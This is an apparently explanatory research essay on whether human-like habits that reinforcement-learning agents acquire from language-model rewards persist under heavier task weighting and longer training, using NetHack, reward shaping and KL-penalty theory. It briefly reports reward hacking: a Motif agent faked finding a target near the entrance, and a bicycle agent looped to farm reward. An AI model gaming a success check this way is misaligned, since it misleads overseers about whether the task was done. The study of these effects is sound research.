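# Does human-like behaviour from language-model rewards survive stronger task rewards and longer training?

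## How a language model's judgement becomes an agent's habits

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number, called a reward, that rates the outcome, and shifts towards the actions that brought larger rewards. Traditionally the reward comes from the task itself, such as points in a game or a mark for a correct answer. Some researchers now add a second reward, which they compute from a large language model's judgement of which events are good. Programs that learn from both often act more as a person would, for example by taking fewer risks or leaving a companion unharmed. These habits might persist or disappear when designers give the task reward more weight, train the program for longer or use a better optimizer.

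### Agents, rewards and returns

Much of the research uses NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, and it makes a convenient example. The player's character starts out with a pet, explores levels that the game generates afresh each time, fights monsters, collects gold and goes down staircases. The agent is the program that picks the moves. Its policy is the rule by which it picks: given what the agent has observed so far, the policy assigns a probability to each available action, such as going north or kicking. After every move the agent receives a reward, a single number that is often zero. The return is the sum of these rewards over a game, with later ones counting for less:

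return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. If entering the second level earns a reward of 50 and γ is 0.99, taking a staircase 100 moves away adds only about 18 to the return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, regardless of how the agent earns it.

### From comparisons to a reward

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) built a second reward for NetHack in three steps. The game prints a short message on about 10 to 20% of its screens, for instance when a door opens or a monster dies. In the first step, a language model (Llama 2 70B) compared half a million pairs of these messages, drawn from an earlier agent's games, and picked the one in each pair that pointed to better play, or neither. For example, it picked a message about a staircase with an orcish helmet beside it over "It's solid stone".

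The second step turns the comparisons into numbers. A small neural network, the reward model, gives each message a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they reproduce the language model's choices as well as they can. The fit rests on one formula. The probability that message a wins against message b is

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning and a lead of two points to 88%. The small network is there for speed. Agents may need billions of moves to learn, and a large language model cannot keep up with them. When Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, ran one alongside a NetHack agent, it often labelled no more than 0.04% of the observations.

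In the third step the agent plays, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it on the sum

α1 × (language-model reward) + α2 × (task reward).

The designer chooses both weights. With α2 at zero the agent learns from the language model's judgement alone.

Between the second step and the third, Klissarov and colleagues divided each score by the cube of the number of times its message had already come up in that game, so that repeating an event soon earns little reward. They also set the lower half of the scores to zero to remove noise. A message about kicking the kitten ranks near the bottom, so its score becomes zero rather than negative. As a result, the agent neither gains nor loses reward from the language model for harming its pet.

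Other methods also add the language model's reward to the task reward, but they produce it differently. Zheng and colleagues train the reward model and the agent at the same time, and in their simplest variant the language model only marks each message as helpful or unhelpful. In the driving simulator of *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), a language model scores each decision from 0 to 10 under a prompt that specifies "smooth, human-like driving", and an adjustable share of that score is added to the simulator's own reward.

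Rewards from a language model can make an agent look human because the model learned from text that people wrote, and then from people's preferences among its answers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting such text well requires a working model of the people in it, including their goals and dispositions. A language model's ranking of game events therefore reflects a good deal of common sense, such as rating an open door as good and kicking a kitten as bad. The agent never sees the text, but the numerical rewards it receives still reflect some human opinion.

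How much human-like behaviour has survived depends on the prompt. The standard prompt in *Motif* asked for play that raises the score, so the language-model reward there already contains part of the task. When Klissarov and colleagues asked for combat instead, the game's query about whether to attack the little dog moved up the ranking. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found a gap between the goals that models and people set themselves, and prompting the models to act as human participants did little to close it. Choosing a goal is different from judging an event, and probably harder, so this result does not rule out using language models as judges. It does mean that researchers need to measure how closely the model's judgements match people's in each case.

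### Other ways in for a human prior

Here, a prior is any inclination the agent gets from a source other than the task. The language-model reward is one way to give the agent a human prior, and it keeps influencing the agent for as long as training includes it.

Another route is through the starting policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) began with a language model already trained on ordinary text, then applied reinforcement learning. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) took the same approach with agents that carry out people's instructions, starting from policies that already had behavioural priors. On this route the policy has human habits from the start of training, but the starting point does not pull the policy back once training moves it away.

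Designers can also penalise the agent for departing from a fixed reference policy, such as a pretrained model or an imitation of human players. The usual choice is the KL penalty, which grows with the statistical distance between the two policies. *MAESTRO* (2025), whose agents control traffic signals, combines such a penalty with a language-model reward. The language model supplies a prior over actions, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from that prior. The penalty's coefficient falls from 0.5 in the first episode to zero in the 200th, after which the prior affects training only through the language-model reward. That reward makes up between 18% and 38% of the total reward, with larger shares on harder tasks.

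The same judgement can have quite different effects on an agent depending on how it is applied. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) marked every morally significant action in 25 text adventure games and added up the severity of each agent's misdeeds per episode. Their baseline agent scored 3.13. They then had a small language model with some training in everyday morality flag bad actions. When each flag reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, the score was 2.15. When each flag instead lowered the agent's estimate of the action's value as it chose, which is closer to a penalty on the policy than to a reward, the score was 1.90. With perfect flags, taken from the researchers' own annotations, the score was 1.26 with the reward penalty and 0.13 with the lowered value estimate.

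Part of that last gap comes from the difference in strength. The adjustment at the moment of choice was 10 points, enough to amount to a ban, while the fine was half a point, and a larger fine might have narrowed the gap. But an older experiment had a similar result. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, tried four ways of combining a model of a human trainer's approval with a task reward, over a range of strengths, on two simple control problems. Steering the choice of action worked best and adding the approval to the reward worked worst. They measured success at the task rather than style, so the parallel is loose. Evidence from agents with a KL penalty, or from chatbots that start as pretrained models, therefore applies only partly to language-model rewards. The direction of an effect may well transfer, but its size probably does not.

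### What counts as human-like, and as losing it

"Human-like" here means acting in ways that people would recognise as normal for the task. The only evidence accepted is behaviour that can be counted, such as how often an agent kills its pet, how long it survives, and how soon it goes down to levels it is too weak for. The definition doesn't cover what goes on inside the agent, and human-like behaviour isn't necessarily good. In the adventure games of Hendrycks and colleagues, expert human walkthroughs scored 14.12 for misdeeds, far above any of the agents, mostly because the experts finished the games, which takes some theft and violence.

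A habit's survival probably depends a great deal on whether it conflicts with the task reward. In one scene from those games, the agent comes across a victim and can help, walk on, steal from the victim or destroy evidence. The game gives zero reward in every case. Helping is therefore free behaviour, and even a faint preference from another source can decide whether the agent does it. In NetHack, killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking kills that would have earned the agent more, yet most people would not kill it unless the game forced them to. Sparing the pet is contested behaviour, because the task reward and the language-model reward favour different actions.

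The task advantage, Δ, is the task reward for the un-human-like option minus the task reward for the human-like one. It is zero for free behaviour and positive for contested behaviour. Where it is negative, training on the task reward alone produces the human-like habit. Exact zeros may be less common than they seem, because a kind detour of even a few moves delays later rewards, and discounting makes delayed rewards slightly smaller. Contested cases are not rare. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 17.2% of the rewarded actions in the expert walkthroughs were immoral, although the walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral actions.

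Dilution is the loss of human-like style as the task reward gets more weight, training gets longer or the optimizer gets stronger. Showing dilution requires measuring the same behaviour before and after the increase, because an agent that lacks human habits afterwards may never have had them. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), the agent earns a reward when a caption of what it has just done resembles a suggested goal. If the caption describes the same event in different words, the agent may not get the reward. An agent that misses its rewards in this way does not acquire the habit, so extra task reward has no habit to remove. Training a comparison agent with α2 at zero is a simple check.

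An agent may also exploit a flaw in the task reward. One of the agents in *Motif*, which was supposed to find a character deep in the dungeon, learned to hallucinate that character near the entrance. This is not evidence that the task had weakened a human habit. Fixing the success test removes the trick but would not remove dilution. The language-model reward can add to the problem. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every extra reward term gives the policy something new to exploit.

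### Two expectations

On one view, stronger task rewards and longer training will remove the human-like style. Training selects for return, and human habits constrain the search, so a thorough enough search will find any higher-scoring behaviour those habits excluded. Marks and colleagues note that networks that start from random weights can reach superhuman play at chess and Go without learning from human games, so strong play does not need a human template. They also expect that a massive increase in the training that follows pretraining will make language models less like the pretrained models they came from. A commenter on *the persona selection model*, the forum thread about their essay, pointed to a scenario in which training for agency starts to have a noticeable effect as its computing budget overtakes that of pretraining. Some measurements fit this view. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports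 that training language models on answers that a program can check makes them less responsive to instructions to adopt a persona, and can make them worse at playing a character. However, this is a decline in the skill of taking on roles, which is different from a default manner of acting, and mixing personas into the training recovered some of the loss.

The rival view is that style persists wherever the task does not oppose it. If two ways of acting earn the same reward, training does not favour replacing one with the other. Marks and colleagues also argue that a network that can already simulate people will tend to reuse that machinery, because adapting it is simpler than building something new. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression is that human-like personas predicted the behaviour of AI assistants no worse at the end of the year. This is an informal judgement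 by researchers at a company that makes such assistants, and it concerns the starting-policy route.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because under both, contested habits can fade when Δ is large and the task has enough weight. They differ on free behaviour, small values of Δ, and how much of the behaviour people care about is free.

They also need testing against two kinds of pressure. Raising α2 relative to α1 changes which policy earns the most. Longer training and a stronger optimizer (a better search, a larger network, more computing power) don't change the best policy, but bring the agent closer to it. An agent that spares its pet after a short run may do so because sparing it earns more under the combined rewards, or because the agent hasn't yet discovered that killing it earns more. Only more training can separate these explanations. For the same reason, the adventure-game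 results are weak evidence of durability. The agents of Hendrycks and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps and obtained less than 4% of the available score, so they had barely begun to learn how much reward misconduct could earn.

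## Theory: what survives when two rewards are added together

The policy that earns the most under the combined rewards shows which human habits those rewards support in the long run and which persist only because training is unfinished. That policy depends heavily on the form of the added reward, and one widely used form doesn't change which policy is best.

### Rewards that cancel out

Extra rewards can have odd side effects. One early agent, which learned to ride a simulated bicycle and earned reward for progress towards a goal, ended up riding in a loop and collecting that reward forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s of the game a score Φ(s), its potential. Each time the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives

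F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

the discounted change in potential. This is potential-based shaping. Over a whole game almost everything cancels, as three moves are enough to show:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of every state in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. After T moves the total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the game goes on, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so every policy receives the same total. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the whole ranking of policies by return is therefore unchanged, including the order of the bad ones.

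Suppose a language model rates every state with a living pet at 5 and every state without one at 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An agent that kills its pet loses 5 at once. An agent that spares its pet loses 0.05 on every move, because 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05, and over an endless game these losses, after discounting, also add up to 5. An agent that waits 100 moves before killing the pet loses the same total. The added reward therefore cannot favour either choice, and the best policy kills the pet if doing so gains even one point of task reward.

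Games that end need one more condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual convention, which is that every final state has a potential of zero. An agent whose pet is still alive then loses 5 on its last move. If the designer forgets this and leaves the final potential at 5, the agent keeps a small bonus for finishing with a living pet, and the best policy may change. That is a bug if the designer only wants faster learning, but if the goal is to keep the pet alive, the bonus is the only part of the scheme that has a lasting benefit.

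Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other form of change to the task reward, apart from rescaling it, can alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A reward guaranteed to leave the task's best policies unchanged therefore cannot preserve contested behaviour once training is complete.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that reads both images and text to guide the potential, but a better model wouldn't help. The potentials don't affect the ranking of policies, whether they are accurate or wildly wrong, even if they improve during training. Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee for the original task no longer follows in some cases, such as when the potential depends on the learner's own changing estimates or policy.

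### A better starting guess

Potential-based shaping can still make a large difference to learning speed. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, analysed its effect on Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table of Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the return from taking one action in one state, and the agent corrects it after trying that action.

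Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward as well as the task reward. The other receives only the task reward, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections. Each correction compares the discounted value estimate for the next state with the estimate for the current one. In the second learner, those estimates already include γΦ(s′) and Φ(s), so the comparison supplies the same term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), that the first learner receives as a reward. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their values will therefore behave identically in both learners. Such rules include always taking the highest-valued action and the two most popular exploration rules.

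A language model's judgement in this form is a first guess about which situations are promising, and experience gradually overwrites it. The quality of the guess matters a great deal early on. Wiewiora points out that a learner whose initial values are too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal, while optimistic values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments. Bahrpeyma limits the exact equivalence to tables and closely related update rules, so it shouldn't be assumed for neural networks. The cancelling sum depends only on the rewards, so it holds for any learner.

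### Rewards the agent keeps

Most language-model rewards are not potential-based. In *Motif*, the agent collects a reward when a welcome message appears, and no later step subtracts it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that the rewards its language model writes come with no guarantee, and notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which policy earns the most reward. Engineers usually treat this as a hazard, but without it these rewards could not give contested behaviour lasting support.

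Take a game in which killing a companion earns 20 task points, sparing it earns 5 units of language-model reward, and α1 is 0.1. Killing is worth 20 × α2 to the agent and sparing is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The two are equal when α2 is 0.025. Below that weight the best policy always spares the companion, and above it the best policy always kills. In general, if the human-like option earns g more units of language-model reward and the other option has a task advantage of Δ, the habit survives at the optimum as long as

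α2 < α1 × g / Δ.

Only the ratio of the two weights matters, since doubling both leaves every comparison unchanged.

The example is simpler than *Motif*, where nothing rewards mercy directly. Keeping a pet alive would have to bring in the five units through other events. Klissarov and colleagues found that their agents were less likely to kill their pets, so keeping them alive may be rewarded indirectly.

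Now suppose a stronger optimizer discovers a use for the kill that is worth 200 points. The threshold falls to 0.0025. A designer who had set α2 to 0.01 and tested the weaker agent would have seen it spare the companion, because 0.2 is less than 0.5. With the same weights, the stronger agent kills the companion, because 2 is greater than 0.5.

Better search can also find more language-model reward. If sparing the companion led to events worth 50 units, the threshold would return to 0.025. In *Motif*, however, the language-model reward is nearly capped. The reward for a message falls with the cube of its count, so repeating one event for an entire game earns in total only about 1.2 times the reward for its first occurrence. By contrast, points for kills and gold keep accumulating. Unless the agent keeps finding new kinds of event that earn language-model reward, better play will probably shift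 the balance towards the task.

Habits that reduce the task return only slightly survive at much higher values of α2. With γ at 0.99, a kind detour of three moves on the way to a 50-point staircase 100 moves away lowers the agent's discounted task return by about 0.54 points. If the kindness earns the same 5 units at α1 = 0.1, it survives until α2 reaches about 0.92, some 37 times the threshold for the companion worth 20 points. If Δ is exactly zero, the habit survives with any positive α1, however large α2 becomes.

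Each decision switches abruptly as α2 rises, but dilution may still look gradual because an agent faces thousands of decisions with different values of g and Δ. The habits that give up the most task reward per unit of language-model reward disappear first. An agent could therefore seem mostly human-like after losing the habits that people most wanted it to keep.

### The price of a preference

Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, give general bounds for this trade. Their agent receives the task reward minus a weighted cost, and the cost measures how far an action's outcomes depart from a preferred distribution of outcomes. If an action leads to outcome o with probability p(o) and the designer prefers probability q(o), the cost is

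c = Σ p(o) log( p(o) / q(o) ).

This is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure as in the KL penalty, but here it compares outcomes rather than policies. The designer writes the preferences by hand, without a language model. The mathematics requires only that the cost be fixed and lie between zero and some maximum C, so it also covers a fixed, bounded language-model reward rewritten as a cost for falling short of the maximum reward. The cost has weight w and the task reward has weight 1, so w corresponds to α1/α2 in the earlier notation.

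Wu and colleagues first bound the damage to the task. Compared with the best task policy, the policy that is best under the combined reward loses at most

w × C / (1 − γ)

of task return. The reasoning is short. The agent gives up task return only when it saves at least as much in weighted preference cost, and that saving can't exceed the largest possible cost summed over the whole future. Read from the other side, this is also the most that a preference can make an optimal agent pay for human-like behaviour. At w = 0.01, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is one point of return.

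The next result gives a condition under which the preference doesn't change the optimal policy. Suppose every state has a single best action for the task. The best task policy remains optimal if, in every state, w × C / (1 − γ) is smaller than the gap in long-run task value between the best and second-best actions. In that range, the optimal policy has no human habits that conflict with the task, so there are none to lose. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it becomes very strict when future rewards count for a lot. At γ = 0.99, the weight must be 100 times smaller than in a one-step problem.

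At the other extreme, as w grows without limit, the best policies approach the lowest total preference cost that any policy can achieve, and task reward matters only for choosing among the policies that achieve it. These roles are reversed for free behaviour, where preference cost decides between policies that earn the same task reward. Wu and colleagues give an example with two actions that both earn a task reward of 1 but have preference costs of about 0.29 and 1.39. Any positive w, however small, rules out the second action.

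The contested case is a one-step choice. The preferred action has no reward or penalty, while the other has a reward of 1 and a penalty of log 4, about 1.386. With the penalty weighted by w, the agent takes the second action as long as 1 − 1.386w is positive, so it switches to the preferred action once w reaches 0.721. The companion example has the same structure, but its switch comes when α1/α2 is 4, because killing earns 20 points and forfeits 5 units.

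Consider an agent choosing between two actions, one with no penalty now but a penalty of 1 on every later step, and the other with a penalty of 1 now and none afterwards. With γ at 0.9, the discounted totals are 9 and 1, so the agent should take the immediate penalty. An agent can therefore act against a preference now to satisfy it better later. This means that even with α2 at zero, a language-model reward does not guarantee the preferred style in every action. For example, an agent might sacrifice its pet if that made possible enough events that the language model rates highly.

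Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment on MiniGrid DoorKey-8x8, a small grid puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The added penalty grew with the agent's distance from the goal. After two million steps, agents with w = 0.01 succeeded 98% of the time, against 90.5% for agents without the penalty. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and Wu and colleagues claim no statistical significance. They compared the penalty only with no penalty at all, so a plain distance penalty or even a constant penalty per move might have worked as well. They also could not confirm which version of the code produced the results. The experiment measured success, not style, so at most it illustrates that a small added reward can help an agent learn its task.

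Their search for a good weight bears more directly on dilution. In each round they trained new agents with a range of weights, scored them by task success, and moved the next round's range towards the weights that scored well. The average weight tried fell from 0.106 in the first round to 0.017 in the fourth, although the spread widened again at the end. This is thin evidence, but the mechanism applies whenever designers tune α1 by task performance and human-like habits reduce task reward. The tuning will then tend to shrink α1, even if nobody has decided to care less about style.

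### How long a losing habit can last

Some methods remove the added reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which reduces the added reward during training so that the task's original best policies are optimal again by the end. Habits that the added reward encouraged but the task reward discourages then have no reward supporting them. They may still appear in the finished agent, because unlearning them takes time.

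A small model gives a feel for how much time. The figures that follow are an original calculation and not a published result. An agent chooses between a human-like option and one that earns Δ more, with α2 at 1 and no language-model reward. Let p be the probability of the un-human-like option. The agent learns by policy gradient, the standard method of adjusting a policy in the direction that most increases its expected reward, and it knows that direction exactly. If one adjustable number, the log-odds ln(p/(1−p)), sets the policy, it rises at the rate Δp(1−p). An agent that almost never takes an option therefore gets almost no push towards it. The probability itself then changes at the rate

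dp/dt = Δ p² (1 − p)²,

and solving this for the time to go from a starting value p₀ to one half gives

[ 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) ] / Δ.

The un-human-like option takes about 108/Δ units of time to rise from a probability of 0.01 to one half, and about 1,013/Δ if it starts from 0.001. One unit of time is 1/(learning rate) updates, so at a learning rate of 0.01 it is 100 updates.

The probability of choosing the other option starts at 0.01 and is still only about 0.02 halfway through the wait. Someone who tests the agent then will find it choosing the human-like option about 98 times in 100, and may well conclude that the habit has survived, although it is already disappearing.

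When both rewards are present, the relevant gap is α2Δ − α1g. In the companion example with α2 at 0.03, slightly above the threshold, the gap is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and p takes about 1,080 units of time to rise from 0.01 to one half. With α2 at 0.1, the gap is 1.5 and the time falls to 72 units. A weight just above the threshold can therefore look safe throughout a very long run. Earlier training that favoured human-like behaviour lengthens the time further because it lowers p, and each tenfold drop in p₀ makes the later reversal take nearly ten times as long.

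A different optimizer can remove most of this delay without changing the rewards. The natural policy gradient rescales each update so that, in this model, the log-odds rise at the constant rate Δ no matter how rare the option is.

| Starting probability of the un-human-like option | Time to one half, ordinary policy gradient | Time to one half, natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13/Δ | 2.2/Δ |
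| 0.01 | 108/Δ | 4.6/Δ |
| 0.001 | 1,013/Δ | 6.9/Δ |

A habit that lasts through a long run with the first method may disappear early in a run with the second.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyse the same kind of learning with one adjustable number per option, which halves the times for the ordinary gradient. Adding a third option slows learning further. In their example the options pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. It drifts towards the second-best option and needs more than 7,000 updates to escape. This is partly because average reward stays low while the agent still takes the worst option, so the second-best option pays more than average and its probability rises. If the second-best option is the human-like one, its probability can rise for a long stretch of training and then fall. An early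 measurement would show task training strengthening a human-like behaviour that it later removes.

Mei and Osband's own method eliminates this trap by reducing or removing the influence of worse-than-average options. With only two options, there is no third to remove, and their bound on the escape time is still roughly inversely proportional to the rare option's starting probability.

Real agents also learn slowly because they estimate the gradient from the actions they happen to take, and an option with a probability of 0.001 comes up about once in 1,000 tries. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves a performance guarantee for this kind of learning, but only for learning rates that are small relative to the gap between the best option and the next best. Small advantages therefore call for small steps as well as many of them. A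 neural network also shares its parameters across situations, so learning in one can shift behaviour in another. Free behaviour is especially exposed to this. In the two-option model, p never moves when Δ is zero and there is no added reward, but in a network a habit that doesn't affect the task reward may drift because of something the agent learned elsewhere.

Human-like behaviour that survives at a checkpoint may therefore still disappear later in training. To test this without training for longer, a researcher can start a second agent with the un-human-like habit and train it on the same combined reward. If the human-like option earns more, the second agent should learn it and end up behaving like the first. If the second agent keeps its habit while the first slowly moves towards it, the first agent's human-like behaviour was left over from its starting point.

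## Theory: what a penalty for leaving the reference policy preserves

A KL penalty can preserve human habits after the task reward starts to discourage them. The penalty grows as the agent's policy π moves away from the reference policy π₀. It applies throughout training, so it changes which policy is best as well as how long the agent takes to reach it.

### Measuring the distance

The cost is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

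D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ).

Here x is anything the agent might do, such as one action, a whole game or a whole written answer. The logarithm compares how often the agent does x with how often the reference policy does, and the sum weights each comparison by how often the agent does x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

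Suppose the reference policy kills its pet in 1% of games. An agent that kills it in half of its games has a divergence of 1.61 nats, and one that always kills it has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.61 nats. An agent that never kills it has a divergence of 0.01 nats. Divergence therefore grows large when an agent often does something the reference policy rarely does, but barely grows when the agent stops doing it altogether. If the agent ever does something the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite.

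This asymmetry helps keep out strange behaviour but gives little protection to rare human-like behaviour. If the reference policy goes out of its way to help a stranger in 5% of games, an agent can stop doing so entirely and diverge from the reference by only about 0.05 nats.

### The best policy under the penalty

Training now looks for the policy with the highest value of

(expected reward) − β × D(π‖π₀).

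The best policy has an exact formula, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Let r(x) be the total reward for x. Since r(x) equals β ln e^(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, which turns the whole objective into

−β Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / (π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β)) ).

The terms π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a proper policy:

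π*(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z.

The objective equals β ln Z − β D(π‖π*). Only the divergence D depends on π. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy.

With two options, the formula multiplies the reference policy's odds by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the task advantage. One example is an un-human-like option that the reference policy chooses 1% of the time, with a task weight α2 of 1 and no language-model reward.

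| β | Share of the un-human-like option, Δ = 1 | Share, Δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1% |

The last column shows the clearest benefit of a KL penalty. At any positive β, free behaviour stays exactly as it was in the reference policy, whereas it can drift in a network without a penalty.

Contested behaviour depends on the ratio of Δ to β. Multiplying the task reward by five has the same effect as dividing β by five, because 5 × (reward) − βD = 5 × [(reward) − (β/5)D]. At β = 1, raising α2 from 1 to 5 therefore increases the probability of the un-human-like option from 2.7% to 60%. A designer who increases the task weight without changing β weakens the penalty relative to the reward, perhaps without noticing.

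The formula also covers agents that have a language-model reward. If the human-like option earns g more units of that reward and the reference policy chooses the other option with probability p₀, the agent chooses the human-like option more than half the time as long as

α2 < ( α1 × g + β × ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) ) / Δ.

Without the β term, this is the threshold for two added rewards. In the companion example, with 20 task points for killing and 5 units at α1 = 0.1 for sparing, that threshold was α2 = 0.025. With a penalty of β = 0.2 and a reference policy that kills 1% of the time, the halfway point rises to about α2 = 0.071. The penalty has about the same effect as nine more units of language-model reward for sparing.

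It also makes the change gradual. The agent kills its companion in 1% of cases at α2 = 0.025, 11% at 0.05 and 95% at 0.1. A habit that has only partly faded doesn't necessarily mean that training is unfinished, since a penalised agent may stay at that level permanently.

The three kinds of pressure therefore affect human-like style differently. Longer training brings the agent to π*, after which more training of the same kind changes nothing. A heavier task weight acts like a smaller β. If a stronger optimizer finds the 200-point use for the kill, the halfway point drops tenfold, to 0.0071. Making the behaviour rarer in the reference policy offsets this only slowly. Cutting p₀ from 1% to 0.1% raises the halfway point in the original example from 0.071 to about 0.094.

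### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r(x)/β) is the strength of the evidence for x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A large β weakens the evidence, so the policy stays close to the reference policy. In their example, r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text x is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

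On this reading, the penalty preserves a distribution over actions, not just a list of permitted ones. Korbak and colleagues point out that under reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, and that this collapse would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have observed it as repetition and loss of fluency in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks. Variety is part of what makes behaviour look human. An agent that opened every game with the same forty moves would seem mechanical, even if a person might have made each one.

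A fixed language-model reward can't easily produce this variety, and Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, shows why the penalty can. Written as a reward, the penalty adds β(ln π₀(x) − ln π(x)) for each action x. This amount depends on the agent's own policy π, so an action gets less reward as the agent favours it more. The rewards discussed so far for sparing a companion don't depend on the agent's policy, which is why the best policy under them switches all at once.

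Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading offers little help in choosing β. It also doesn't explain why reward has been observed to rise roughly with the square root of the divergence in training from human feedback.

### When answers are only right or wrong

Much recent training of language models uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in mathematics and programming. The reward then takes no account of style, and the formula gives a more reassuring result. *PerMix-RLVR* works it out for a model that picks a style, such as a tone of voice or a way of laying out an explanation, and then reasons towards an answer in that style. If the reference model uses style s with probability π₀(s) and answers correctly in that style with probability μ(s), the new share of the style is proportional to

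π₀(s) × [ 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) μ(s) ].

As β approaches zero, the term with μ(s) becomes much larger than the 1, and each style's share tends to its reference share times its success rate, rescaled so that the shares add up to one. Sampling many answers from the reference model, discarding the wrong ones and counting the styles of the rest would give the same mixture.

Suppose a model explains its work in a chatty style 80% of the time and a terse style 20% of the time. The terse style succeeds 60% of the time. If the chatty style succeeds 50% of the time, its share in the limit is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 77%. If the chatty style succeeds only 5% of the time, its share falls to 25%.

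| β | Chatty share if it succeeds 50% of the time | Chatty share if it succeeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 79% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 27% |
| Approaching 0 | 77% | 25% |

Even an extremely heavily weighted task reward does limited damage here, because the reward for a correct answer, unlike a game score, can't exceed 1. Once the model has stopped giving wrong answers, chatty and terse correct answers get the same reward, and the penalty keeps them in the same proportions as in the reference model.

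Removing the penalty is different from making it very small. With β at exactly zero, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same reward, whether it is 77% chatty, entirely chatty or entirely terse. Whether a style survives then depends on the starting policy, the optimizer and luck.

The limit also assumes that the model can learn to be right in every style. Suppose instead that it can choose its style but can't improve its success rate in either one, perhaps because the problems are too hard. Each style's share is then proportional to π₀(s) e^(μ(s)/β) (an original calculation, not a result from the paper). If the chatty style succeeds 50% of the time and the other style 60%, the chatty share is 71% at β = 0.2 but under 3% at β = 0.02, and it goes to zero as β does. A small difference in success rate, which was harmless in the table, can therefore eliminate a style when β is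 small. Real training probably falls somewhere between the two cases, with success rates affecting style more on problems near the edge of the model's ability.

*PerMix-RLVR* treats its division into style and reasoning as a simplification, since the two are entangled in real models. Its experiments give some idea of the size of the effect. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was trained on school mathematics problems, and two other language models then scored how well it kept to an assigned persona.

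| Model | Persona consistency | Linguistic habits | Mean of five measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.19 | 2.44 | 2.76 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 2.53 | 2.31 | 2.39 |
| Right-or-wrong reward with KL penalty | 3.06 | 2.13 | 2.79 |
| The same, with personas mixed into training | 3.41 | 2.44 | 2.87 |

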